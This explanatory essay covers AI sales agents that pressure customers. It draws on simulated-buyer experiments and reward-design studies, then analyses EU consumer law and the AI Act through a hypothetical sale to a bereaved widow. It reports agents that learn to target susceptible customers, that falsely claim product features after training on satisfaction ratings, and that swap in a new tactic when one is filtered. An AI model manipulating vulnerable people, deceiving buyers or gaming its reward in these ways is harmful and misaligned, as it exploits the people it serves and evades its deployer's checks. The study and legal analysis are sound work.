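Chen cut real conversations off partway through and had Claude, playing a parent, write the customer's next reply. Another model then sorted the real and simulated replies into stages, such as resisting, deliberating or deciding to buy. Because both replies followed the same conversation, differences between them should mostly come from the simulated customer.

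The simulated parents were fairly accurate for people who went on to buy. For people who didn't buy, the simulated parents resisted in 13.5% of replies, compared with 25.1% for the real parents, and deliberated in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%. One real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated version asked how much it cost. The table shows how replies varied with the seller's previous move, for buyers and non-buyers together.

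| Seller's previous move | Replies compared | Resisted, real | Resisted, simulated | Deliberated, real | Deliberated, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 85 | 10.6% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Building rapport | 19 | 21.1% | 15.8% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Pitch | 161 | 11.8% | 5.6% | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Push to close | 169 | 18.9% | 10.7% | 41.4% | 52.1% |
| Answer to an objection | 94 | 31.9% | 29.8% | 26.6% | 43.6% |
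| Reassurance | 67 | 40.3% | 29.9% | 13.4% | 14.9% |

The simulated parents seem to be too agreeable in general, which makes pushing look safer than it is. Their resistance was 8.2 percentage points too low after both a push to close and a neutral question. Chen's conclusion that the error is concentrated on pressure tactics is therefore only partly right. The extra deliberation after a pitch is large and very unlikely to be chance, but a pitch may simply describe the service.

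Suppose a developer tunes an agent on such buyers, and the agent pushes to close the sale at turn 7 of a conversation like the widow's. A real customer might say "no thanks" and leave, which would end any chance of a reward. The simulated customer more often says that she will think about it, which gives the agent another chance to sell. Training then makes the push more common, because the main deterrent, customers leaving, happens too rarely.

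This is an inference, since Chen did not train an agent. The effect would also depend on the reward. Among non-buyers, the simulated parents reached the deciding stage as often as the real ones (4.3% for both), so a reward given only for completed purchases might be less affected than one that also credits interest, as SalesLLM's does. The evidence comes from one service, covers only the next reply, and relies on a model to label the stages.

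Telling the simulated parents that they could be bored or impatient made them more realistic on average, but only because it made the future buyers too resistant. The simulation still didn't distinguish parents who should lose interest from those who shouldn't.

A company that deploys an over-trained agent will probably correct it when real customers start leaving. However, pressure may keep working on people who are too polite, lonely or frightened to end the chat, because they behave more like the simulated buyers. If the company then retrains the agent on its real sales, the agent could learn to pressure only these customers, which is the pattern Williams and colleagues found.

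### Counting what happens after the sale

A reward can also depend on what happens after the buyer pays. Suppose 100 people have each declined a home warranty once. The first reward gives one point per sale. The second also subtracts one point for each cancellation and two for each complaint. The figures in this example are invented.

| What the agent does after the refusal | Sales | Cancellations | Complaints | Reward for sales alone | Net reward |
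|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions and stops | 20 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 19 |
| Pressures everyone | 30 | 12 | 3 | 30 | 12 |
| Pressures only the five people least likely to object | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 | 22 |

An agent that chooses at random between stopping and applying pressure will pressure some share *p* of people. Its average reward per person for sales alone is 0.20 + 0.10*p*, which is highest when it pressures everybody. Its average net reward is 0.19 − 0.07*p*, which is highest when it pressures nobody. The two cases use the same training algorithm and differ only in scoring.

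In the last row, the agent uses selective pressure to make three extra sales to people who neither cancel nor complain. This scores higher than honest selling even under the net reward, which counts customers who silently regret a purchase the same as satisfied ones.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested delayed scoring on a simulated shopping assistant. The assistant could see the specifications of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. The researchers measured the shopper's true benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable product at a good price.

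Training the assistant on ratings given straight after the chat raised satisfaction but pushed the true benefit below zero, so the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, when neither did. When the simulated shoppers learned how the purchase had turned out before rating it, satisfaction and true benefit both rose.

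This supports scoring a sale later, but televisions are an easy case. A buyer can notice the wrong resolution on the first evening, but may not know for years whether a five-year warranty was worth buying. Liang and colleagues could also calculate the true benefit because they had written the shopper's needs themselves, whereas a deployer has only indirect signs of what a real customer needs.

### From simulated buyers to deployed agents

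None of these studies used a sales agent's training records to trace its pressure on real customers back to the reward. They cannot establish that any agent now on the market learned to pressure buyers this way, or how common such agents are. Several of the trained models were also small and are now old. A stronger model might follow a ban on pressure more reliably, or might be better at spotting who will give in.

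False urgency and similar tricks were rare in Tannenbaum's field experiment, which suggests that a deployer can prevent at least deceptive pressure.

Simulations are especially poor at predicting how many people in the widow's position would pay at turn 10. A researcher who builds a simulated widow has to decide how frightened, tired or trusting she is, and those choices largely determine the result. Auditors can still use simulated buyers to test what an agent will say, but to measure how it affects customers they would need real transcripts matched with later cancellations, which the companies hold.

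## EU law now in force: the unfair practices directive and the AI Act

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, a practice can be unlawful if it is likely to distort a typical consumer's decision. Judges use their own judgement, not statistics, to decide how a typical consumer would react, so an EU regulator does not have to know how many people in the widow's position would pay at turn 10. Each member state carries out the directive through national law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets it when national courts ask.

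The UCPD does not mention AI, but it covers any act, omission or communication by a trader that is directly connected with selling to consumers. *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* notes that the Court of Justice has confirmed this includes one-to-one practices. The directive can therefore apply to turn 8 even though only the widow saw it.

If the warranty company sells to customers in the EU, it is the trader. The definition also includes anyone acting in a trader's name or on its behalf, so a vendor that runs the agent for the company and earns a fee on each sale could count as a trader too. A vendor that only supplies the model probably would not.

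The UCPD still applies in December 2026. Its latest amendments, which mostly concern environmental claims, took effect on 27 September, according to the European Commission. They didn't change the definitions of trader and undue influence. The Commission has proposed replacing the directive, but that proposal isn't law.

A court starts with the most specific rules. It checks a blacklist, then the rules on misleading practices, then those on aggressive practices, and applies a general clause only if none of these covers the practice.

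### The blacklist

Annex I of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists the practices that are unfair in all circumstances. A regulator does not have to show that these practices have any effect on consumers. The list is closed, so a judge cannot add a new chatbot tactic to it.

Point 7 bans false claims that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time. The claim must also be made in order to get an immediate decision and deprive consumers of the time to make an informed choice. The false deadline at turn 6 of the warranty conversation closely fits this description. A false deadline does little except hurry people, and at turn 10 the agent repeats it to a woman who has asked to wait until the weekend. These facts suggest the required purpose, though the company might object that software has no purposes and that nobody on its staff wrote the line.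 A court can also demand evidence that the deadline was real and treat the claim as false if the company has none.

Other entries are a poorer fit:

- **Point 12** bans materially inaccurate claims about the risk to a consumer's personal security, or her family's, if she doesn't buy. At turn 8 the agent only asks a question, and the risk is real. If it had told her that furnaces like hers usually fail in the first cold week, point 12 might apply.
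- **Point 26** bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, email or other remote media. The Commission's guidance on the directive suggests that nagging, meaning repeated interruptions to get someone to accept something, could qualify. But the widow opened this chat, and the agent pressed her twice after refusals, which may not be persistent enough. The ban is a better fit for the long-running follow-up that Sierra markets.
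- **Point 30** bans telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood is in jeopardy if she doesn't buy. An agent that pleaded, as some companion apps do, that it would be switched off without this sale would probably fall outside the ban, since software has no job or livelihood to lose.

A deployer that removes the false deadline therefore has little to fear from the blacklist, even if it leaves turn 8 as it is.

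### Which consumer the court has in mind

For practices outside the blacklist, the court has to consider the effect on consumers. It usually judges this by the average consumer, who is presumed to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Critics have long complained that real people are less careful.

The Court of Justice addressed that complaint in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22). Compass Banca, an Italian bank, offered personal loans together with insurance against risks unrelated to the loan. Customers could refuse the insurance, but the Italian competition authority thought the presentation made the two look inseparable, an effect called framing. As Hinrichs and De Hert recount in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (2025), the authority wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures. The bank considered this disproportionate, and in 2019 the authority fined it €4.7 million. On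 appeal, an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer should be treated as having ordinary mental biases.

In November 2024, the Court held that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions and that national courts may take them into account. But it must be "duly established" that the practice would distort a reasonable person's behavior in the specific situation; the mere risk of a bias isn't enough. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a rather high threshold and expect national courts to apply it differently.

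The existing experiments would be of limited help to a regulator, because a court would want evidence closer to the case of a frightened customer and a five-year contract. But the Court of Justice considered customers' circumstances as well as their biases. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) highlights the circumstances the Court listed, including that loan applicants are normally in need, that the contracts were complex and that customers had little time to decide. A regulator could make a similar list for the widow.

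Article 5(3) sets a different benchmark for vulnerable consumers. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the behavior only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. The trader must also have been able to foresee this. The court then considers how the average member of that group would react.

Age is on that list, and a company that sells home warranties can foresee that some of its customers will be old. But a regulator would have to show that people of 79 are particularly vulnerable to a message like turn 8, and the studies described earlier don't separate out older buyers. Bereavement probably explains the widow's vulnerability better, but it isn't on the list. The list may not be exhaustive, however. Recital 19, in the directive's preamble, introduces the same traits with "such as", and in its guidance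 the Commission also treats them as examples and accepts that vulnerability can depend on the situation. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but a court may follow that reading.

Article 5(2) also adjusts the benchmark when a trader directs a practice at a particular group, making the average member of that group the test. An agent that writes turn 8 around a widow's fear of living alone is arguably directing it at people in her position, or even only at her. But the average consumer is meant to be an objective standard, and treating one buyer as a group would turn each case into an inquiry into that buyer's psychology.

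### Misleading statements and silence

Article 6 prohibits false information, and true information presented deceptively, if it is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The information must concern a listed subject, such as the price, a specific price advantage or the need for a service. Article 6 also covers the false deadline, whose likely effect is fairly easy to show because the widow had planned to wait.

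Turn 8 is harder to call misleading, because an average consumer knows that an old furnace might fail on any night and that the agent can't tell which. A regulator could still argue that a question about the heat failing tonight implies that the furnace is about to break.

A challenge to slanted advice is more likely to succeed. In *Compass Banca*, the Court indicated that framing, though not aggressive in itself, could mislead customers. A shop that presented an agent like the one in the e-book experiment as an impartial guide could breach Article 6, or Article 7, which also covers hidden commercial intent.

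Article 7 mainly concerns the omission of material information. When a trader gives a product's features and price so that a consumer can buy, it must also mention any right to withdraw from the contract. Bird & Bird warn that an AI agent might wrongly tell a customer that the statutory 14-day withdrawal period has expired. The agent in the warranty conversation never mentions a withdrawal period, even when it gives the monthly price, the term and the total at turn 2.

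If the contract includes such a right and the company doesn't disclose it elsewhere before she pays, the omission could be unlawful. The omission also matters for turn 7, because a buyer who knows she can talk to her son at the weekend and then withdraw has much less reason to dread the deadline.

### Aggressive practices and the degree of pressure

Article 8 sets three conditions. The trader must use harassment, coercion or undue influence. This must significantly impair, or be likely to significantly impair, the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct. It must also cause, or be likely to cause, the consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

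The warranty conversation isn't naturally described as coercion, and two further pushes are weak evidence of harassment, so the case depends mostly on undue influence. The unfair practices directive defines this as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, even without physical force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

Whether a sales chatbot has a position of power is debatable. The widow owes the company nothing and can close the window, but the agent controls the offer, has a complete record of what frightens her and does not tire. A regulator could reasonably call that power, though the company would reply that any well-briefed salesperson has most of the same advantages.

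*Orange Polska* (C-628/17) gives the best guidance on pressure. The Polish telecoms company sent couriers with contracts to customers, who had to decide whether to sign while the courier was there. Agence Europe's *Court clarifies notion of unfair commercial practice* reports that the Polish consumer authority thought this limited consumers' autonomy. In June 2019, the Court of Justice held that the procedure was not aggressive in itself, even if customers had no time to study the documents at their convenience.

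According to *ECJ in Orange Polska* (2019), the Court described undue influence as pressure that amounts to "forced conditioning of the consumer's will". The trader's conduct must make the consumer uncomfortable and confuse their thinking. The Court's examples include warning the consumer that any delay in signing would mean less favourable terms later, and a courier telling the customer that he could get a bad assessment from his employer if the customer refuses to sign.

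The agent gives almost the same warning about delay at turns 6 and 10. The example, as reported, does not depend on the warning being false. So if the warranty price really did end at midnight, point 7 of the blacklist would not apply, but using the deadline to rush someone who had asked for time could still be an aggressive practice. Merely mentioning a real end date should be safe, since buyers need to know it.

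In *Compass Banca*, the Court limited the concept of undue influence by holding that framing does not in itself involve acts of pressure, even if it biases people. The compliment at turn 4 may make the widow more receptive, but under this approach it is probably not undue influence.

Article 9 lists what a court must consider in deciding whether there was harassment, coercion or undue influence:

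- the timing, location, nature or persistence of the practice
- threatening or abusive language or behavior
- the exploitation of a serious misfortune or circumstance of which the trader is aware
- disproportionate obstacles to using contractual rights, such as the right to cancel
- threats of action that the trader cannot legally take

Timing and persistence count against the company, since the agent keeps pressing a tired woman a month after her husband's death. The company will answer that she had every relevant fact about the warranty and could have called her son. *ECJ in Orange Polska* criticises the Court for saying little about how much pressure a consumer is expected to withstand, so it is hard to predict which side would win. Much may depend on whether the company exploited her bereavement.

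### Whether the trader is aware of what the software knows

Article 9(c) covers a trader who tries to influence a consumer's decision by exploiting a specific misfortune or circumstance "of which the trader is aware" and which is serious enough to impair her judgement. A husband's death is a misfortune, and a court would probably accept that it can impair a widow's judgement a month later. At turn 8, after she has refused the sale, the agent tries to reopen it by reminding her of her fear of managing alone. But she told the software about her situation, and it is possible that no employee read the chat until after she paid, so the trader may not have been "aware" of it.

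The company can argue that, in the ordinary meaning of "aware", it is not aware of information in a file that nobody has opened. The wording of Article 5(3) supports this view. For vulnerable groups, it refers to what a trader "could reasonably be expected to foresee", whereas Article 9(c) requires awareness. This difference would have little point if a trader that ought to have known something were automatically aware of it.

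A company can be responsible for everything its chatbot writes without knowing everything that customers write to the chatbot. The definition of a trader doesn't treat the company as having this knowledge. It covers "anyone" acting on a trader's behalf, which naturally means a person or a company, and an AI sales agent is neither.

A company could cite either of two academic works on automated marketing to show that its software may exploit a weakness nobody there knows about. Hacker (2023), in *Manipulation by algorithms*, observes that a trader must know who belongs to a particular group to target it, but warns that models may find and exploit weaknesses in ways their users did not intend. *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* describes automated tests that find the most persuasive technique for each consumer without the company knowing what each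 change to the algorithm does.

The regulator can point out that the widow typed the information into the channel the company had provided. If she had told a human salesperson, the company could hardly claim to be unaware just because the manager hadn't heard. The company chose to have software receive such messages and act on them at once. If that choice made the company unaware, it could avoid Article 9(c) by automating its sales and not reading the transcripts. That result would be hard to reconcile with the directive's aim of a high level of consumer protection.

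A regulator could also cite Article 11, but it offers only limited help. It allows authorities to order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proving intention or negligence, but the trader's awareness is part of the description of the practice in Article 9(c). The legislators included awareness there even though they removed the need to prove intention elsewhere.

Neither *Orange Polska* nor *Compass Banca* dealt with this question, so the last column of the table is a prediction.

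| How the misfortune comes to affect the sale | Where the information is | Is the trader aware? |
|---|---|---|
| She mentions it, and an employee reads the chat before the agent continues | With an employee | Yes |
| She mentions it, and the agent uses it, but no employee reads the chat | In the transcript | Probably |
| The agent infers from her repeated question that she is confused, and the platform notes this in her customer record | In the company's files, as a guess | Arguable either way |
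| Training has taught the agent to push people who write as she does, and nothing records why | In the model's parameters | Probably not |

The regulator has the better argument where the customer states her misfortune, as the widow does. A message to the company's own sales agent can be treated as a message to the company without deciding whether software can know anything. The case is different when the agent infers that a customer is confused, because the inference may be wrong, and it would be odd to hold that the company was aware of a confusion that never existed. Even a correct inference might not concern a circumstance grave enough for Article 9(c).

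In the last row, the agent could do the same harm as in the others. Williams and colleagues showed how this might happen when their chatbots learned during training to treat a susceptible minority differently. Under a strict reading of awareness, the company would be safest when it understood its agent least. If it audited the agent and found the pattern, it would have trouble claiming general ignorance, but it might still not know about any particular customer's misfortune.

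The regulator could still win if it lost on awareness. Article 9 lists factors to weigh, so a court could find undue influence from the agent's persistence and the deadline's pressure. Awareness would matter most against a more careful deployer whose agent sets no deadline and sends only the turn 8 message, once, after a single refusal.

### The general clause and its consequences

The general clause in Article 5(2) applies if neither of the more specific tests does. It prohibits a practice that is contrary to professional diligence and likely to materially distort consumers' economic behavior. Professional diligence means the special skill and care that people can reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice, good faith or both.

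The clause does not require a position of power or awareness of a misfortune. A regulator could argue that a careful seller would not let an agent use a bereaved customer's fears against her after she had asked to consult her son. The standard refers to *honest* market practice, so the company could not defend persistent follow-up just by showing that it is normal in its industry.

The regulator must still show material distortion, which means appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an *informed* decision. This is hard to prove for turn 8, because the widow already had the information about coverage and price. A court would have to accept that fear can impair this ability by interfering with how a person uses information, just as a lack of information can. That reading is plausible because Article 9(c) refers to misfortune impairing judgement, but *Compass Banca* still requires the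 regulator to show that judgement was impaired, or was likely to be, in the particular situation.

Authorities can order a trader to stop an unfair practice even without proof of a loss. Consumers harmed by such a practice must have access to remedies such as compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned. Competitors can also take action, and Bird & Bird note that in Germany a cease-and-desist letter can quickly lead to formal proceedings.

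*Compass Banca* adds a remedy that would suit the widow. The Court held that once an authority has found a trader's practice unfair, it may order that trader to give customers time to think, unless something less intrusive would work equally well. The authority may not impose such a cooling-off period on traders generally as a precaution. An order to end the sales pitch when a customer asks to consult someone would probably be even easier to justify, since the company would lose only the sales it makes by not waiting.

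### The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation

The AI Act, the EU's general regulation on artificial intelligence, prohibits some uses of AI outright. These bans have applied since February 2025. They cover both placing a system on the market and using it, so they can apply to vendors as well as deployers.

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting a person's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

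Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans exploiting listed vulnerabilities, such as age. The ban applies only if the exploitation has the objective or effect of materially distorting behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Neither ban requires the trader to know of a misfortune, because an effect is enough. This makes the AI Act a better fit for an agent that has learned to apply pressure without anyone noticing. The false deadline is a deceptive technique, and turn 8 is at least arguably a manipulative one. Using a customer's fear to counter her refusal would be hard to defend as lawful persuasion under the Commission's 2025 guidelines.

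The main obstacle under the AI Act is the requirement of significant harm, which the UCPD does not impose. Bird & Bird explain that this includes harm to financial interests. The factors in the Commission's guidelines include the harm's severity, duration and reversibility, and the person's vulnerability. The widow's commitment of $5,340 over five years could be serious on a small pension but trivial for a wealthy homeowner, and the warranty may pay for a new furnace. A right to withdraw in the first two weeks would also make the harm more reversible, provided she knew she had that right.

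Ordinary pressure over a $90 purchase would probably fall outside the AI Act, because even a thousand modest losses, added together by a regulator, don't obviously amount to significant harm to any one person. The same pressure could still breach the UCPD.

Under Article 5(1)(b), the regulator would also have to show that the agent exploited a listed vulnerability, most likely the widow's age. The company would argue that turn 8 might have worked just as well on a widow of 45. *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement* finds the Act's approach to vulnerability ambiguous and argues that private litigation could help clarify it. Article 5(1)(a) looks like the stronger ground for the warranty conversation because it requires no listed vulnerability.

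### The duty to reveal that the seller is an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed under their own name, to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances. The duty starts in August 2026, according to Inside Privacy. On that timetable it now applies to AI sales agents, unless the Act's schedule has since changed.

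If the warranty company bought its agent, the duty to disclose that the agent is an AI falls first on the vendor. Labelling a chat window "AI assistant" would normally satisfy this duty. A telephone agent with a warm voice and a human first name, like the Thai telesales agent, needs a clear statement that it is an AI. Relying on the exception for obvious cases is risky with older customers, because a 79-year-old may not notice what a regular chatbot user would notice immediately.

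Article 50 would do little to protect the widow from pressure. An agent could say at the start that it is an AI and then send all the same messages about the warranty. Article 50 doesn't entitle her to speak to a person either. Inside Privacy reports that EU consumers have no general right to human contact when dealing with a business's chatbot, though some financial services laws provide for human intervention. Those laws could help her if national law treats the warranty as insurance.

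### Why the Digital Services Act reaches few sellers' chatbots

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. It at first seems like the obvious rule for a manipulative chatbot.

But Article 25 applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, which store information that their users supply and make it available to the public. A company that sells its own warranties on its own website generally isn't an online platform, even if it uses an elaborate chatbot.

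A marketplace that ran its own AI sales agent would be an online platform, but Article 25 of the Digital Services Act excludes practices covered by the UCPD or EU data protection law. Since the UCPD covers almost all sales by businesses to consumers, it would usually govern the marketplace's sales pitch, and the same arguments about pressure and awareness would apply.

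## The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (DFA), COM(2026) 1100. It would extend the Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative interfaces to ordinary sellers such as the warranty company. It would also repeal the UCPD, carry over that law's tests for misleading and aggressive practices, and add a chapter of rules on digital selling.

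The DFA is only a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a text. Neither had taken a position when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog published *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) a day later. Both had asked for action in this area, so outright rejection seems unlikely. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of comments by researchers, cites a timetable under which the whole act would bind traders by 2030 at the latest.

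### One law and larger fines

Each member state has its own version of the UCPD, and the Commission wants to replace all 27 with a single regulation, partly to reduce differences between countries. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the more important reason is enforcement, because the Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly. At present, the Commission helps national authorities coordinate their cases but cannot bring its own.

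Under the proposal, the Commission could investigate large cross-border infringements and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cases, the maximum fine available to national authorities would still have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. If a seller earned €500 million worldwide, including €40 million in the countries where it broke the rules, the national maximum could be as low as €1.6 million, while the Commission could fine it up to €30 million. The Reuters report by Foo and Biesemans (2026), *EU threatens significant fines for unfair online trade practices*, led with the 6% figure.

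Few warranty companies would face the Commission's power, which covers "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the current cooperation rules, that means harm in at least two-thirds of the member states, together holding at least two-thirds of the EU's population. If the revised rules keep a similar threshold, national authorities would still handle a company that pressures widows in one or two countries. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), companies based outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative there. This would at least give regulators someone to contact.

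### Bereavement as a source of vulnerability

Under the UCPD's Article 5(3), bereavement counts as a vulnerability only if a court treats the list as non-exhaustive. The DFA's version lists disability, age and credulity, and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A widow could qualify because of her husband's death, whatever her age.

As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, the new words in Article 5(3) come from Article 9(c) of the UCPD, which concerns exploiting a misfortune. But Article 9(c) applies only to a misfortune the trader is aware of, and the new words leave out that condition. If Article 5(3) otherwise keeps its present standard, the test would be what the trader could reasonably foresee. A regulator could argue that any company selling home warranties could foresee that it will sometimes deal with people whose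 partner has just died, whether or not an employee read this particular chat.

This is probably the proposal's most useful change for someone like the widow, but it only settles whose reactions the court considers. The regulator would still have to show that the sales pitch was unfair. If the regulator argued that exploiting her misfortune was a sign of undue influence, it would face the awareness problem again, because the Commission says it has kept the substance of the rules on aggressive practices. The company could also argue that grieving people are not a clearly identifiable group.

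In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the change as a clarification of how the law has developed. But the gravity requirement could exclude some people. A customer who is lonely, or short of money until the end of the month, might count as vulnerable under the Commission's existing guidance without having suffered a grave misfortune.

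### Whether a conversation is an online interface

Article 10 of the DFA would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording comes from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface, even where other unfair selling rules also apply. Under Article 5(4)(c), breaching Article 10 or any other rule in the new chapter would be unfair in itself.

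The ban in Article 10 looks promising for turn 8 of the warranty conversation, where the agent asks what the widow would do if the heat failed tonight, because it mentions neither a position of power nor awareness of a misfortune. The regulator would still have to prove manipulation. The word "otherwise" also suggests that manipulation is one way of distorting behaviour, in which case the regulator would also need evidence that the message was likely to change a decision.

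The regulator would first have to show that the ban covers conversations. The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites, parts of websites and apps. The EU's current consumer enforcement rules use a similar definition but limit it to software that gives consumers access to a trader's goods or services. If the DFA uses the term in either sense, the chat window on the warranty company's website is an online interface.

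A message in the window is not necessarily part of how the company designs or operates that interface. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* quotes the Commission's consultation, which described dark patterns as practices "deployed through the design of digital interfaces". The company could argue that turn 8 is a message from its agent, and that the design consists of the window, the buttons and the payment link. It could add that if Article 10 covered the agent's messages, it would also cover a human employee's typed replies, even though the rules on aggressive practices already cover those.

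The regulator's answer is that an AI sales agent's design consists almost entirely of its instructions, its sales target and the point at which it stops or carries on. The company chose all three, and together they produced turn 8. The ban also covers *operating* an interface, which naturally describes running a chatbot. This seems the better reading for software, but stating it in the final text would be safer than leaving it to a court.

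Spoken sales are harder to classify. A voice assistant inside a shop's app is much like a typed chat. A telephone agent is also software that a seller operates, so it arguably fits both existing definitions, but a customer who answers her landline has not gone online in any ordinary sense. If a court excluded telephone calls, the agent could make the same appeal to fear by phone without breaching Article 10. Only the carried-over tests would apply, which would be an odd result for older people who prefer the phone.

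### What the blacklist adds

The DFA would keep the UCPD's blacklist and add a new part on deceptive design. In *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Dolejš reports that the combined list has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns, and names three of the ten. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) mentions fake notifications. The table compares these four with the warranty conversation.

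| Pattern | Closest turn | Would it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Creating an impression of scarcity | 6: the price ends today | Probably not. The claim concerns a price and not the supply of warranties, though the existing ban on false time limits covers it. |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | 8: what would she do if the heat failed tonight? | Arguably. The question makes waiting look reckless, but never says so. |
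| Making it seem that there is no alternative to the highlighted option | 10: the agent sends a payment link | Weakly. The agent offers no way to wait, but she can close the chat. |
| Fake notifications | None | No. |

The entry for the second pattern was probably written with buttons in mind, such as one labelled "No thanks, I don't want to protect my home", which shops use to make people feel foolish for declining. Turn 8 serves the same purpose, but the agent composed it for one customer, and a court would have to decide how far the entry extends beyond labels. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, had asked for a broader ban on "emotionally manipulative framing" designed to pressure people, wording that would describe turn 8 much better.

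The Commission could later add or modify patterns in the digital part of the list without a full legislative procedure. It might, for example, ban traders from using a customer's mention of a bereavement to reopen a sale she has refused. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts disputes over whether the EU treaties allow such additions, since only the legislature may decide the essential elements of a law. Sibony and colleagues support the power but want it to cover the entire blacklist, including practices that do not involve a screen. AI agents that sell by telephone are a reason to extend it, because the Commission might otherwise be able to ban a tactic in chat but not in a call.

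Article 29 might help, because it would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new chapter. Suppose the company removes turn 8 from its chats and has a voice agent call the same customers that evening with the same question. A regulator could argue that the company moved the tactic to avoid Article 10. But if Article 10 doesn't cover calls, the company can reply that it has complied with everything the chapter requires.

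Article 29 refers to conduct, not intention, which could matter for agents that learn. When one tactic is filtered out, such an agent may replace it with another, as the booking chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did. Article 29 might cover a similar substitution by a sales agent if the new tactic undermined a rule in the chapter and was not just another way to sell.

### Profiling and personalised prices

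Article 12 of the DFA would prohibit a trader from using profiling (automated assessment of a person from their data) to target advertising when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. It would also prohibit such targeting when the trader uses data that EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive, such as information about health or religion.

Neither describes the widow. Her age, her loss and her fear of managing alone are not obviously health data. The answer might be different if she had mentioned taking medication for depression, so her protection could depend on whether she names a diagnosis. A reply in a sales chat also may not count as targeted advertising.

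The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment, the study of costs and benefits behind the proposal, included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this ban does not appear in Article 12. The omission is surprising because the Commission's explanatory memorandum describes its mandate as covering online profiling "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited". If a sales message can count as advertising, the wider ban would have fitted turn 8 better than anything in Articles 12 and 13.

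Article 13 protects vulnerable adults, but only from personalised prices. A trader who is reasonably certain that a customer is vulnerable, or a minor, could not use profiling to set a price likely to harm that customer. The article would not apply to the warranty conversation, because everyone pays $89 a month. It might apply if the agent could give discounts. For example, the agent might offer a hesitant homeowner the warranty for $79 a month but charge the widow $89, a difference of $600 over five years, because her messages suggested that she was too frightened to bargain.

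The agent could be reasonably certain of what she told it outright. Her repeated question about the furnace is less clear, since it may or may not be a sign of confusion. Neither article requires a trader to process extra personal data to find out whether a customer is vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it also means that a company faces more legal risk under Article 13 if it looks for signs of vulnerability than if it ignores them.

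Other parts of the proposal would help after the sale. Xinhua reports that the DFA would make digital subscriptions easier to cancel and ensure access to human customer service. A home warranty bought online may not count as a digital subscription, so the cancellation rule may not cover it. Access to a person would be new, but an employee the widow reaches after turn 10 can only help her undo a purchase.

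### Software that buys for the consumer

Articles 26 and 27 concern software that concludes contracts on the consumer's behalf. They would apply if the widow had asked a software assistant to find and buy a warranty for her. They do not govern the seller's agent in the warranty conversation, because that agent acts for the company and the widow makes the purchase herself.

The law firm William Fry explains in *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026) that Article 26 applies to any trader who offers consumers a system that buys on their behalf, which can include a retailer's own shopping assistant. A shop's chatbot that only recommends products is not covered. If the shop lets it place orders without the customer's intervention, the chatbot becomes the buyer's agent as well as the seller's, and the shop has to follow Article 26. According to Dolejš, the law firm Bristows thinks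 even simple tools with fixed rules could qualify, and software remains covered when the user approves each purchase.

When first using the agent, the consumer would have to choose how much it may do alone. She could confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria she sets, such as a price above some limit, or let the agent make contracts without confirmation. She could change this choice at any time. Before she approves a contract, the agent would have to give her the basic facts, including the price and the seller's identity.

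If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the seller, Article 26(4)(b) requires the agent to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer chose earlier. The table shows how the settings would work for a shopper who wants to approve anything above $60 a month.

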